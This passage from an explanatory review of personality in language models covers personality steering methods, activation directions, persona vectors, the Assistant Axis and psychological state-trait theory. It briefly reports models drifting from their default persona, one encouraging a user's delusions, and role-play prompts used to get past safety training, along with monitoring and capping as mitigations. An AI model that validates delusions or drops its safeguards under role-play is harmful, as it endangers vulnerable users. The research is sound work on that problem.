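|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BFI | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, IPIP-NEO | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, BFI | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting, but the difference is small, especially in the larger model. The trained models also had the trait and its level in their instructions, so these figures measure what training adds to a prompt. A more extreme score isn't necessarily more realistic, since hardly anyone gives the highest possible rating on every item for a trait. The better argument for training is that the correlations between traits in the supervised models were closer to those in people.

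An independent comparison favours prompts. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting, fine-tuning and changes to the network's activity on four models, for both emotions and personality. Prompting was consistently effective but gave limited control over intensity. For emotions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best prompt with examples produced text with the intended emotion 87 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for supervised fine-tuning.

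### Trait scores as an input to the network

BIG5-CHAT treats each trait as either high or low, but PsychAdapter (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *npj Artificial Intelligence*) accepts any value. The user supplies five numbers in standard deviations from the human average, so (0, 0, +3, 0, 0) means extremely extraverted and otherwise average.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, PsychAdapter converts the five trait scores into a longer list of values that influences the layer's output, without putting the scores in the prompt. Training adjusts this conversion so that the model predicts the next word better when it receives the trait scores that go with a text. For example, if extraverted writing mentions parties more often, using the extraversion score improves the predictions. The adapter for Gemma 2B adds only 55,296 weights to the model's two billion.

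PsychAdapter's training text consisted of roughly 500,000 tweets and 700,000 blog posts, according to Stanford HAI's *Today's AI Talks Like "Nobody." New Research Gives It Real Personality* (2026). The people who wrote these posts hadn't taken a personality test. Their scores were estimates from a program built from other people's survey answers and writing, so PsychAdapter learned to associate extraversion with the language that program scored as extraverted, including any it scored wrongly.

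Two psychologists with doctorates read groups of five short texts that the adapter had produced at trait settings of −3, 0 and +3, and judged which group was low, neutral or high. They were right 87.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. When every text began with "I like to", accuracy rose to 91.0 percent. The high-extraversion texts mentioned drinking with friends, while the low-extraversion texts mentioned books and computer games.

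Those levels are far apart. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about one person in 740 is above +3. In an earlier version of the paper, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also used five levels 1.5 standard deviations apart. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched 68 to 77 percent of the texts to the right level, depending on the model and the opening words, compared with 20 percent by chance. That is good evidence of graded control, though even these steps are larger than most differences between two people. All the texts resemble social media posts, so we can't tell from them how an assistant with the adapter would answer a question about taxes.

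### Reaching an exact profile

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) presents a two-stage method meant to match a full profile of five numbers from 0 to 100 while keeping the conversation natural. Two of the three researchers had previously developed Big5-Scaler.

In the first stage, a small network called an encoder turns the profile into a soft prompt. This is a sequence of 64 vectors that the model reads as if they were tokens, although they don't correspond to any words. Only the encoder learns. Part of its training data is dialogue, with about 30,000 examples from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores. The other part is questionnaires, for which the researchers calculate the "correct" rating directly from the profile:

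rating = 1 + 4 × (target / 100), rounded

A target of 75 for extraversion gives a rating of 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-keyed items, where the scale runs the other way.

The soft prompt made the model's replies less natural, so the second stage uses DPO and is meant to make them more natural. The model writes five candidate replies, and another model rates how natural each one is and estimates the speaker's traits. The researchers score each reply by subtracting the error in the traits from the naturalness rating, then train the model to prefer the highest-scoring reply over the lowest.

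Their measure of faithfulness has two parts. To measure monotonicity, they raise one target from 0 to 100 and correlate it with the questionnaire score. To measure recovery error, they assign 25 random profiles and compute the typical distance (root mean square) between target and score. A method can do well on the first and badly on the second. If scores rise only from 40 to 60 as the target goes from 0 to 100, the correlation can be a perfect 1, but the recovery error is about 23 points, compared with 28.9 for a method that scores 50 every time.

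Cho and colleagues compared FATE-5 with four earlier approaches, including DPG, in which a second network converts the profile into changes to the model's weights. Activation steering shifts the network's internal values along a direction associated with a trait. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns are based on the judgments of people who read conversations between two simulated speakers, picked the speaker with more of a given trait (random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time) and rated naturalness from 0 to 100.

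| Method | Monotonicity | Recovery error | Trait identified | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big5-Scaler | 0.93 | 20.7 | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Activation steering | 0.45 | 28.8 | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | 0.67 | 28.8 | 71.2% | 53.6 |
| DPG | 0.74 | 28.5 | 69.9% | 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 0.99 | 10.5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

FATE-5 has by far the lowest recovery error, and it did similarly well on two other models, with errors of 8.9 and 12.4. But it is the only method in the table that trained on questionnaires. The researchers also tested it on inventories they had kept out of training, although one of these, the BFI-2, is a revision of the BFI, which they had trained on. Activation steering produced questionnaire scores no closer to the targets than a constant 50, yet readers identified the trait about as often as they did with FATE-5. Readers can therefore notice a personality even when the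 recovery error is high.

The readers saw only ten conversations per method, so one conversation could move a result by up to 10 points, and the gap between 78.7 and 73.3 percent is weak evidence of a difference. Stronger evidence comes from three AI judges, who rated 100 conversations per method on each of three models. They identified the trait 73 to 76 percent of the time with FATE-5 and 51 to 65 percent with Big5-Scaler.

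Training on the questionnaires seems to have improved conversation as well as test-taking. When Cho and colleagues left the questionnaires out of the training, the AI judges' accuracy on FATE-5's conversations fell from 75.3 to 51.3 percent, which is almost chance.

The low figures for the older methods should be treated with some caution. Cho and colleagues wrote their own versions of PsychAdapter, DPG and activation steering for the comparison. Their PsychAdapter acted on only the middle half of the layers, while the original acts on all layers. The models were also small, with 8 to 13 billion weights. Serapio-García and colleagues found that larger models follow personality prompts better, so prompting might do better against FATE-5 in a larger model.

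### Choosing a method

| Method | Finest control tested | Longest test | Preparation | Needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded adjectives | nine levels | separate answers and posts | none | no |
| Big5-Scaler | 0 to 100, error of 18 to 25 points | 20 turns | none | no |
| BIG5-CHAT | high or low | separate answers | fine-tuning on dialogues | normally |
| PsychAdapter | five levels, 68 to 77% identified | short posts | training on 1.2 million posts | yes |
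| FATE-5 | 0 to 100, error of 9 to 12 points | 10 turns | two rounds of training | yes |

None of these methods has been thoroughly tested for spillover, meaning unintended changes in other traits. The best direct evidence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues. In a PaLM model with 62 billion weights, openness stayed near 3.00 when they targeted each of the other traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted more, but less than when the prompt targeted them directly.

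The psychologists who evaluated PsychAdapter judged only the trait the researchers had changed, so a gain in extraversion might have come with an unnoticed loss of conscientiousness. FATE-5's recovery error covers all five traits together and would rise if they interfered with one another, but it measures only self-reports. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), researchers changed one trait at a time through features inside the network. They expected other traits to change too, but left measuring this to later work.

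Changing one trait without shifting the others makes sense as a goal for a product, since a company that wants a livelier assistant presumably doesn't want a less careful one. It isn't quite the right goal for a realistic character, because the five traits are correlated in people, though weakly.

Evidence on long conversations is also limited. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) lists drift in long contexts as a weakness of persona prompts, and the falling observer ratings in *Stable Personas* also suggest drift. Cho and Cheong report that Big5-Scaler's characters stayed consistent over 20 turns, but they measured this by comparing each speaker's last message with the earlier ones. One similarity score was 0.999 for all three models, which suggests that it would be high for almost any conversation. They also did not compare the messages with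 the requested traits, so a character that lost its assigned personality after two turns and stayed bland could still score high.

Training might hold up better than prompting in long conversations, because the change is in the weights or acts on every new token and so can't be pushed out of the context window. The BIG5-CHAT dialogues have only one reply each, PsychAdapter generated isolated posts, and FATE-5's conversations ended after ten turns, so none of them tests this in longer conversations.

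Prompts require no training, but a long description takes up part of the context window in every conversation. Training requires computation up front instead, and can make traits awkward to combine. A developer can't simply join a model trained for extraversion to another trained for conscientiousness, although there are ways to merge small adapters. PsychAdapter and FATE-5 avoid this problem by taking all five trait values at once. Both need access to the network's internals, so outside developers can't use them with closed models such as GPT and Claude, and have to rely on prompts or whatever fine-tuning the company offers.

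## Are personality traits represented inside the network?

PsychAdapter and FATE-5 set a model's traits from the inside, but neither shows where an ordinary model stores information about personality. Other researchers have looked for it in the numbers a network computes as it processes and generates text, and have found directions in those numbers that track each of the Big Five. Pushing a model along one of these directions often changes how it writes, but whether this means the model has the trait is much more doubtful.

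### How to find a direction

For every token in the text, each layer of a language model computes several thousand numbers, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in this space along which a trait appears to rise or fall.

The simplest way to find one needs some texts that are high in the trait and some that are low. A researcher runs them all through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

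direction = average activation on high texts − average activation on low texts

Suppose a layer had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two extraverted texts give (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average to (5, 4). Two introverted texts give (1, −1) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

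To read a new text's position along the direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

position = activation · direction

A text at (4, 2) has the position 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0. The extraverted average is 6.2 and the introverted average is 1.2, so this text is slightly on the extraverted side of their midpoint, 3.7. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates Big Five levels from positions like this.

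Steering uses the same direction to change what the model writes:

new activation = activation + α × direction

With α = 2, the point (4, 2) moves to (5.2, 3.6) and its position rises from 4.0 to 6.0. A negative α moves the point towards introversion. The model's weights stay the same.

If the texts have graded scores instead of high and low labels, researchers can fit a regression:

trait score = direction · activation + constant + error

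The two methods can give quite different directions. A difference of averages includes everything that separates the two sets of texts. A regression finds the combination of numbers that best predicts the score, even if the rest of the network hardly uses it.

### Directions from 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used regression to look for the five traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five inventory as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Prince Hamlet and Tony Soprano, and explain each answer in character. The ratings gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations became a description of the character. The researchers then recorded the model's activations as it answered ten ordinary questions in line with each description. Some questions invited a personal answer, while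 others, such as "What are the primary colors?", did not.

The directions also worked on material outside the inventory. When prompts contained adjectives typical of the high or low end of a trait, the model's activations along that trait's direction cleanly separated the two groups, with the best separation in the middle to late layers.

So the network holds information about the personality a prompt describes, which isn't very surprising, since a model could hardly answer in character without it. The descriptions also stated each character's attitudes, and Llama had assigned the trait scores itself, so the directions show what Llama associates with extraverts rather than what extraverts are like.

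Steering gave mixed results. Frising and Balcells showed the model five introverted and five extraverted statements and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. As they raised α, its choices moved from introverted statements to extraverted ones. Half of the statements came from the inventory they had used to find the direction. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength. In open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, the researchers read the outputs and saw little change. The model wrote gibberish when α went beyond 0.4 in either direction, so they couldn't use stronger steering.

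Steering has changed free text in other studies. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) steered five models using differences between average activations on the BIG5-CHAT dialogues. When Llama 3 8B described how it would act in everyday social situations, a GPT judge's trait scores differed by about 2.1 points on a five-point scale between upward and downward steering. The text remained mostly fluent.

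The point at which researchers add the direction may explain part of the disagreement. Frising and Balcells added theirs only at the last token of the prompt, so its influence could fade over a long answer, while Bhandari and Fay's team added theirs at every step of generation. How researchers find the direction probably matters too. In small Llama models, *The Steerable Self* found that directions computed as differences of averages raised judges' trait scores by about 25 percent at the best layer. The paper also tested directions from probes, which are simple models trained to read a trait from the activations. These peaked at the same layers but did not steer reliably, so a direction that is good for reading a trait can be poor for changing it.

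### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an automated way to find a trait's direction from only a description of the trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses the procedure and describes its steps. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. It also writes 40 questions likely to reveal the trait and a guide for scoring the answers from 0 to 100. The model under study answers 20 of the questions with both kinds of prompt, and the other 20 are kept for testing. The persona vector is the model's average activations on answers that express the trait minus its average activations on answers that don't.

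*Persona Vectors* mainly studies evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (make things up), which are traits developers want to avoid, rather than the Big Five. A developer can monitor a model's position along each trait's vector to notice when a prompt is pushing the model towards that trait. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the vectors can also detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning.

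Chen and colleagues also propose steering during training to prevent such changes. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains. Because the vector already supplies the trait that the data would otherwise teach, training shifts the weights less toward that trait. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to both ends of each Big Five trait. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of how strongly the model's answers expressed six of the ten tendencies.

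| Tendency | Without steering | With the strongest push |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 62.4 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 20.8 |

The model was already so dependable that the score could hardly rise. Self-interest barely changed, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found a similar pattern with 53 traits, including the Big Five, in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering hardly changed traits that the models showed by default, and it produced the largest gains in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Part of this contrast comes from the measure, because a trait with a high starting score can't gain much on a scale that ends at 100. Several personality traits were easy to steer in Qwen3 8B but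 hard to steer in gpt-oss-20b, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

### Do the five traits have separate directions?

Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the five traits were separate inside the network, the cosines between their directions should be close to 0.

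Frising and Balcells found that the trait directions were nearly perpendicular. Bhandari and Fay's team concluded that the traits share much of the same space, because in four models three dimensions accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the variation among the five directions. The overlap is less striking than those figures suggest, because three dimensions would account for 60 percent of the variation even if the five directions were perpendicular and equally long, or 75 percent if their average were subtracted first. Feng and colleagues call their vectors "approximately orthogonal" (nearly perpendicular), but their nervous and careless vectors pointed partly the same way.

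Differences in method could explain much of this conflict. If the extraverted texts also sound more curious than the introverted ones, a difference of averages will mix some openness into the extraversion direction. Regression can remove some of that overlap. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so low cosines could also come from noise. Noise can't fully explain Frising and Balcells' result, because their directions for the same trait agreed reasonably well across different parts of the text.

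The angle between two attributes' directions also depends on the layer. In *ORBIT* (2026), the directions for the same two attributes were nearly perpendicular in some layers and strongly opposed in others, so a cosine from a single layer doesn't describe the whole network.

Even perpendicular directions can have overlapping effects, because later layers combine activations in complicated ways. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) compared unaltered Big Five directions with versions made partly or fully perpendicular, in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 8B. They conclude that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", which limits how independently anyone can control them. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* that making the directions geometrically independent did not guarantee independent effects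 on behaviour.

One practical remedy is to find the directions in sequence. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* finds each new direction with the earlier pushes already applied, so the new direction accounts for their effects. Without this step, the method was much worse at setting several traits at once.

Zai and colleagues instead looked for a direction for each combination of two tendencies. They used eight categories from Carl Jung's theory of personality, which has much weaker scientific support than the Big Five. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best mix of the two single-tendency directions differed from the combined direction by 0.38 on average, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match). Mixes of unrelated directions differed from it by 0.77. The combined direction therefore seems to be partly a sum of the two single ones, though some resemblance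 is likely anyway because the same fictional characters can appear in the data for both.

Traits that occur together in behaviour may not have similar representations inside the network. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 versions of Qwen3 8B, each towards a different trait, and measured the direction in which training had shifted each version's activations from the base model. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosines, even those for opposite traits, largely because every version shared a general effect of fine-tuning. The traits had formed six groups based on the models' behaviour, but only the empathy group reappeared among the directions more clearly than chance would predict.

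The evidence so far doesn't show that every model has five separate personality directions that any method would find. A model whose directions overlap could still have traits, since the Big Five are also somewhat correlated in people.

### From a direction to a trait

Even a direction that perfectly predicted a model's extraversion score could represent somebody else's personality. A model needs to keep track of which characters are shy to continue a novel, and registering that a user is shy may help it answer them well. The direction from Frising and Balcells was good at detecting an extravert described in the prompt, which doesn't require the model itself to be extraverted.

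A direction can also mix a trait with a writing style. Extraverted texts may contain more exclamation marks and more mentions of parties, and a difference of averages includes both. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these components in Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few more interpretable features. Some features changed only the tone, such as by making the text more formal or childlike. Others introduced a subject such as animals or teaching, and a few gave role-played characters habits of the default assistant, such as repeatedly offering help. A direction that changes a judge's extraversion score could consist mostly of tone.

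Steering is better evidence than prediction alone that a network represents a trait. If pushing activations along a direction changes the output, the rest of the network must respond to that change. But a strong push can produce activations that ordinary text never does, so the model may not use the direction this way in normal operation. A successful push also doesn't show that one quantity affects many kinds of behaviour, as a trait is supposed to.

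Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this last point in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion weights while the models filled in questionnaires and, separately, while they played two risk-taking games. The questionnaires were the BFI, scored for the profile that goes with risk-taking in people, and an inventory about risky activities. One game was the card game from *The Personality Illusion*. In the other, a player pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and loses the reward if the balloon bursts.

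The researchers built directions from four kinds of material. The table shows the typical effect of each, measured against the spread of effects from random directions. The researchers counted an effect as real if it was above 3.5 on this scale.

| Source of the direction | Effect on self-report | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five profile of a risk-taker | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Description of a risk-taking person | 6.6 | 0.7 |
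| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.9 (BFI), 33.4 (risk inventory) | 6.2 |
| The model's own choices in the game | 1.8 | 42.1 |

Directions derived from descriptions of a person changed how the models described themselves but had no clear effect on how they played in any of 40 tests. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed how they played but not how they described themselves. Only 7 percent of this effect on play carried over to the other game, so these weren't directions for risk-taking in general either.

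Only the instructions changed both self-reports and behaviour, largely through surface cues. When the researchers removed the part of those directions that matched these cues, especially words for large quantities, only 32 percent of the effect on behaviour remained. They also combined a direction for self-report with an opposing one for behaviour. In 69 to 89 percent of these cases, depending on the model, the model described itself as more willing to take risks while playing more cautiously, or the reverse.

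This result goes further than the earlier comparisons of questionnaires and tasks because the same internal steering was applied in both, which makes a difference between the two prompts a less convincing explanation for the gap. Risk-taking is only indirectly connected to the Big Five, so the failure of the Big Five profile alone would not mean much, but the plain descriptions of a risk-taker failed too. Larger models might behave differently, and so might traits such as warmth that consist more of how someone talks.

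### Locating the default persona

Lu and colleagues looked for representations of whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For every role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. The researchers kept the answers in which the model took on the role and averaged the model's activations over them.

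They then looked for the dimensions along which the roles differed most. The main one was very similar in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and analysts and reviewers at the other. The default persona was almost at the analysts' end. Lu and colleagues defined a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, to measure how close a model is to its default persona:

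Assistant Axis = average activation as the default persona − average activation across the other roles

In a repeat of the work with 240 traits, the default assistant end of the axis had traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm", which fits the questionnaire profile of a conscientious, emotionally stable assistant. Part of the axis seems to predate instruction tuning. Pushing two base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's base model also used fewer words for extraversion and neuroticism, while Llama's used fewer for openness.

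### Drift away from the default persona

The researchers next had AI-simulated users talk to the three models for up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default persona while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions even after the user said relatives were worried.

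A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, rather than changing gradually as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Practical questions could also bring a model back after it had drifted.

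Models were more likely to give harmful answers after moving away from the default persona, but they did not always do so. The correlation between a model's position relative to the default persona and its rate of harmful answers on the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52. A model playing an angel was about as far from the default as one playing a demon, but the model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

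To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

new activation = activation + (minimum − position) × direction, if the position is below the minimum

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a minimum of 5 would move the text at (4, 2) to (4.6, 2.8), and a text already above 5 would not move. Applying such a minimum at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used a role to get around safety training, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones. The capped models also responded better in the replayed conversations, for example by suggesting that an isolated user seek contact with other people.

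The finding that coding keeps models in their default persona may hold only for short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions, where a model works through many steps on its own. Some drifted from that persona almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift mostly affected their tone and how they described their identity. Shortening the conversation history, as coding tools do when it gets too long, didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of the assistant's role largely undid it.

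Role-play doesn't seem to replace the default persona completely. Danilov and colleagues found that Gemma kept many of the assistant's features when it played a teacher, a janitor, a robot or a dog, but these features were missing when it wrote about characters in a story. They also found a group of features for immersive, theatrical writing that were normally active in role-play and stories, but sometimes became active when a user expressed strong emotion, even with no role in the prompt. This happened at once in Gemma, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into the theatrical style over several turns.

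## What is a personality state, and how does a model's personality vary with the situation?

A personality state is how strongly someone expresses a trait at a given moment. A shy person who is chatting happily at a party is in an extraverted state for an hour or two. Language models seem to vary in a similar way. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, a model's distance from its default persona depended mostly on the user's latest message. This could mean that models are unreliable, or that they respond to situations much as people do. Psychologists debated the same question about people for decades, and some of their methods for settling it also work on models.

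### The dispute over traits

In 1968 Walter Mischel challenged the idea of traits in the book *Personality and Assessment*. If extraversion is a general tendency, the most talkative people at a party should also be the most talkative in a seminar. According to *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004), Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour in different situations and found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Mischel later wrote that the book had upset people because it proposed that researchers had spent years "looking in the wrong places".

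Fleeson measured states directly by having people carry a small device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour on the five traits several times a day, from 1 to 7. A typical person's ratings varied more from one occasion to the next than average ratings varied between people, and about as much as emotions do. But people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another.

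Fleeson concluded that both sides of the dispute were right, and proposed treating a trait as a distribution of states. Introverts and extraverts both have loud and quiet moments, but extraverts act more extraverted on average. People also differ reliably in how much their states vary. For extraversion, Fleeson found that the amount of variation partly reflected how strongly a person reacts to relevant cues in the situation. Whole Trait Theory, which Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme set out in 2015, adds an explanation of why states vary, based on a person's goals, beliefs and feelings.

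### If-then patterns

Averages leave out the situations in which a person acts a certain way. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that this link between situation and behavior is part of personality. Two children may be equally aggressive overall, but one lashes out when an adult gives a warning and the other when a peer tries to be friendly.

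Their evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The researchers defined situations by what happened to the child rather than by place, since a child can be both teased and praised in the same dining hall. They used five situations: another child teased or provoked the child, another child approached in a friendly way, an adult praised the child, an adult warned the child, or an adult gave the child a time-out.

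For each situation, Mischel and Shoda measured how far each child's behaviour was above or below the average for all the children, which removed the effects that the situation had on everyone. They then split each child's encounters into two samples and correlated the child's pattern across the five situations in one sample with the pattern in the other. If children had only a general level of aggression plus random variation, these correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. The children's patterns were therefore stable to some degree, though only weakly for some behaviours.

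Among 63 college students, those who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if-then patterns were much more stable, with a correlation near 0.5. People who call themselves consistent may therefore be referring to the stability of these patterns.

Trait activation theory holds that a trait affects behaviour only when the situation contains cues relevant to that trait. Tett and Burnett (2003), in *A personality trait-based interactionist model of job performance*, distinguish five features of a job that affect whether a trait shows in behaviour: demands, distracters, constraints, releasers and facilitators. A call-centre script, for example, is a constraint because it gives an outgoing worker and a reserved one the same words to say.

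### Dividing a score into trait, situation and error

Rolf Steyer and other psychologists turned these ideas into a statistical model called latent state-trait theory, which they presented to personality researchers in *Latent state-trait theory and research in personality and individual differences* (1999). Its basic equation is

observation = trait + situation-specific deviation + error

The trait and the deviation together make up the state. If the three parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the observations, and each part has a share:

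consistency = trait variance / total variance

occasion specificity = deviation variance / total variance

Suppose the variances are 0.3 for the trait, 0.5 for the deviation and 0.2 for error. Consistency is then 30 percent and occasion specificity is 50 percent. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* explains that these two add up to the reliability of the measurement, which here is 80 percent. The other 20 percent is error. To separate the deviation from error, researchers need at least two measurements of each state, such as two halves of a questionnaire, because a single score per occasion can't show whether someone was unusually lively that day or measurement error changed the score.

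The shares can leave out information, as an example with three imaginary assistants shows. Each extraversion score is an average over so many conversations that error is negligible.

| Assistant | Small talk | Planning a trip | Complaint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

A and B react to the situations in the same way, but A is always one point higher, so they have a stable difference in trait. A and C have the same average but react in opposite ways. A test that ignored the situation would give A and C the same score, although a customer with a complaint would find A subdued and C very lively.

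For A and B alone, the overall average is 3.0, and the squared distances of the six scores from it add up to 5.5. If each assistant always scored its own average, the sum would be 1.5. So 27 percent of the variation is between the assistants and 73 percent is within them. With C included, the figures are 25 and 75 percent.

But the causes differ. For A and B, all the variation within assistants comes from situation effects that they share. With C included, those shared effects account for 8 percent of the total, and the assistants' individual ways of reacting account for 67 percent. A large share of variance "within persons" therefore doesn't show that anyone has their own if-then pattern. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* points out that in studies of daily life, researchers often don't know which situations people were in, so the deviation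 mixes the two effects. Researchers who test models choose the situations, so they can separate them.

### Adaptation or inconsistency?

If each of C's scores came from a single conversation, the rise from 2.5 to 4.5 could be a reaction to the situation or an accident. Repeating the test would help show which. If C scores about 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 again, the pattern is stable. If it scores 4.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the average and spread are the same, but the two patterns correlate at −0.5, and C is merely inconsistent.

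The summer-camp method carries over to models with few changes:

1. Put several assistants through the same kinds of situation, with many different conversations of each kind.
2. Divide the conversations into two halves and average each assistant's scores for each situation in each half.
3. Express each average as a distance above or below the average of all the assistants in that situation, in standard deviations.
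4. For each assistant, correlate the pattern in one half with the pattern in the other.

The third step removes changes that all the assistants share. If A and B were the only assistants in the test, this step would leave each with a flat line, even though both reliably become quieter when a customer complains. A company can skip the step if it only wants to know whether its own assistant changes predictably, but the step matters for deciding whether the pattern is specific to that assistant.

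The conversations need to differ in wording, not just in random token choices, because a pattern that holds for only one phrasing of a complaint isn't a reaction to complaints in general. An advantage of studying models rather than people is that a researcher can repeat the same situation a hundred times with no memory carrying over from earlier trials.

An assistant that reliably becomes curt with unhappy users would pass the test, because a stable pattern can still be a bad one. To call a change fully adaptive, a researcher also needs evidence that it suits the situation.

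### Who is the person?

In a study of children, each child is clearly the individual with the personality, but with a language model that individual could be at least three things. If the weights count as the individual, GPT-5.2 is one individual, and every character it plays is one of its states. If the system prompt does, a bank's assistant and a school's tutor are different individuals even when they run on the same weights. If the persona does, it can stay the same individual when the model changes, as a company hopes it will when it upgrades the model behind a named assistant.

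What counts as trait variance depends on whether we treat each character or the model's weights as the person. Suppose one model plays a shy character and an outgoing one in ten situations each. The difference between the characters is a trait difference if each character is a person. If the weights are the person, it is variation within a single individual, and there is no other individual to compare it with.

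A short persona prompt also leaves out most of what Mischel and Shoda mean by a personality. In their theory, a person has a stable system of beliefs, expectations, feelings and goals, and their if-then pattern arises because different features of a situation activate different parts of that system. A prompt that describes someone as "energetic, sociable, talkative" sets a level of extraversion but hardly specifies how the character behaves when a shop refuses a refund. The model has to fill that in from what it has learned about such people, so the same persona could have different if-then patterns on two models.

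For an assistant in use, it is probably most practical to attribute personality to whatever stays the same between conversations, normally the weights and the system prompt together, and to treat what the user provides as the situation. In a system that rewrites its own persona during the conversation, the part that stays the same is the rule for rewriting it.

### Three meanings of "latent"

"Latent" means hidden, and research on personality in models uses the word for three quite different things.

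| | Statistical factor | Activation direction | Variable in a controlling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | a quantity estimated from the pattern of many scores | a direction in a network's internal values | a number stored by software around the model |
| What it describes | differences between respondents or occasions | the processing of a text in one model | the setting the system is using |
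| Main uncertainty | how accurate the estimate is | what the direction represents | whether the model's text matches the setting |

Steyer's latent states and traits are statistical factors, whereas a "latent space" is normally the space of a network's internal values. If a program stores "extraversion = 0.7" and writes a matching prompt, the user can't see that variable, but the developer knows its exact value.

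The programmed trait setting, readers' ratings and the network's activations can disagree. Suppose a program sets assistant C's extraversion to 4.5 when a customer complains. Readers might still rate the reply at 3.5, because a complaint leaves little room for cheerful chat. The activations might have moved a long way along an "extraversion" direction that mostly tracks exclamation marks. Evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the others, so a paper that reports a model's "latent personality state" needs to explain which one it measured.

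### The same persona in four conversations

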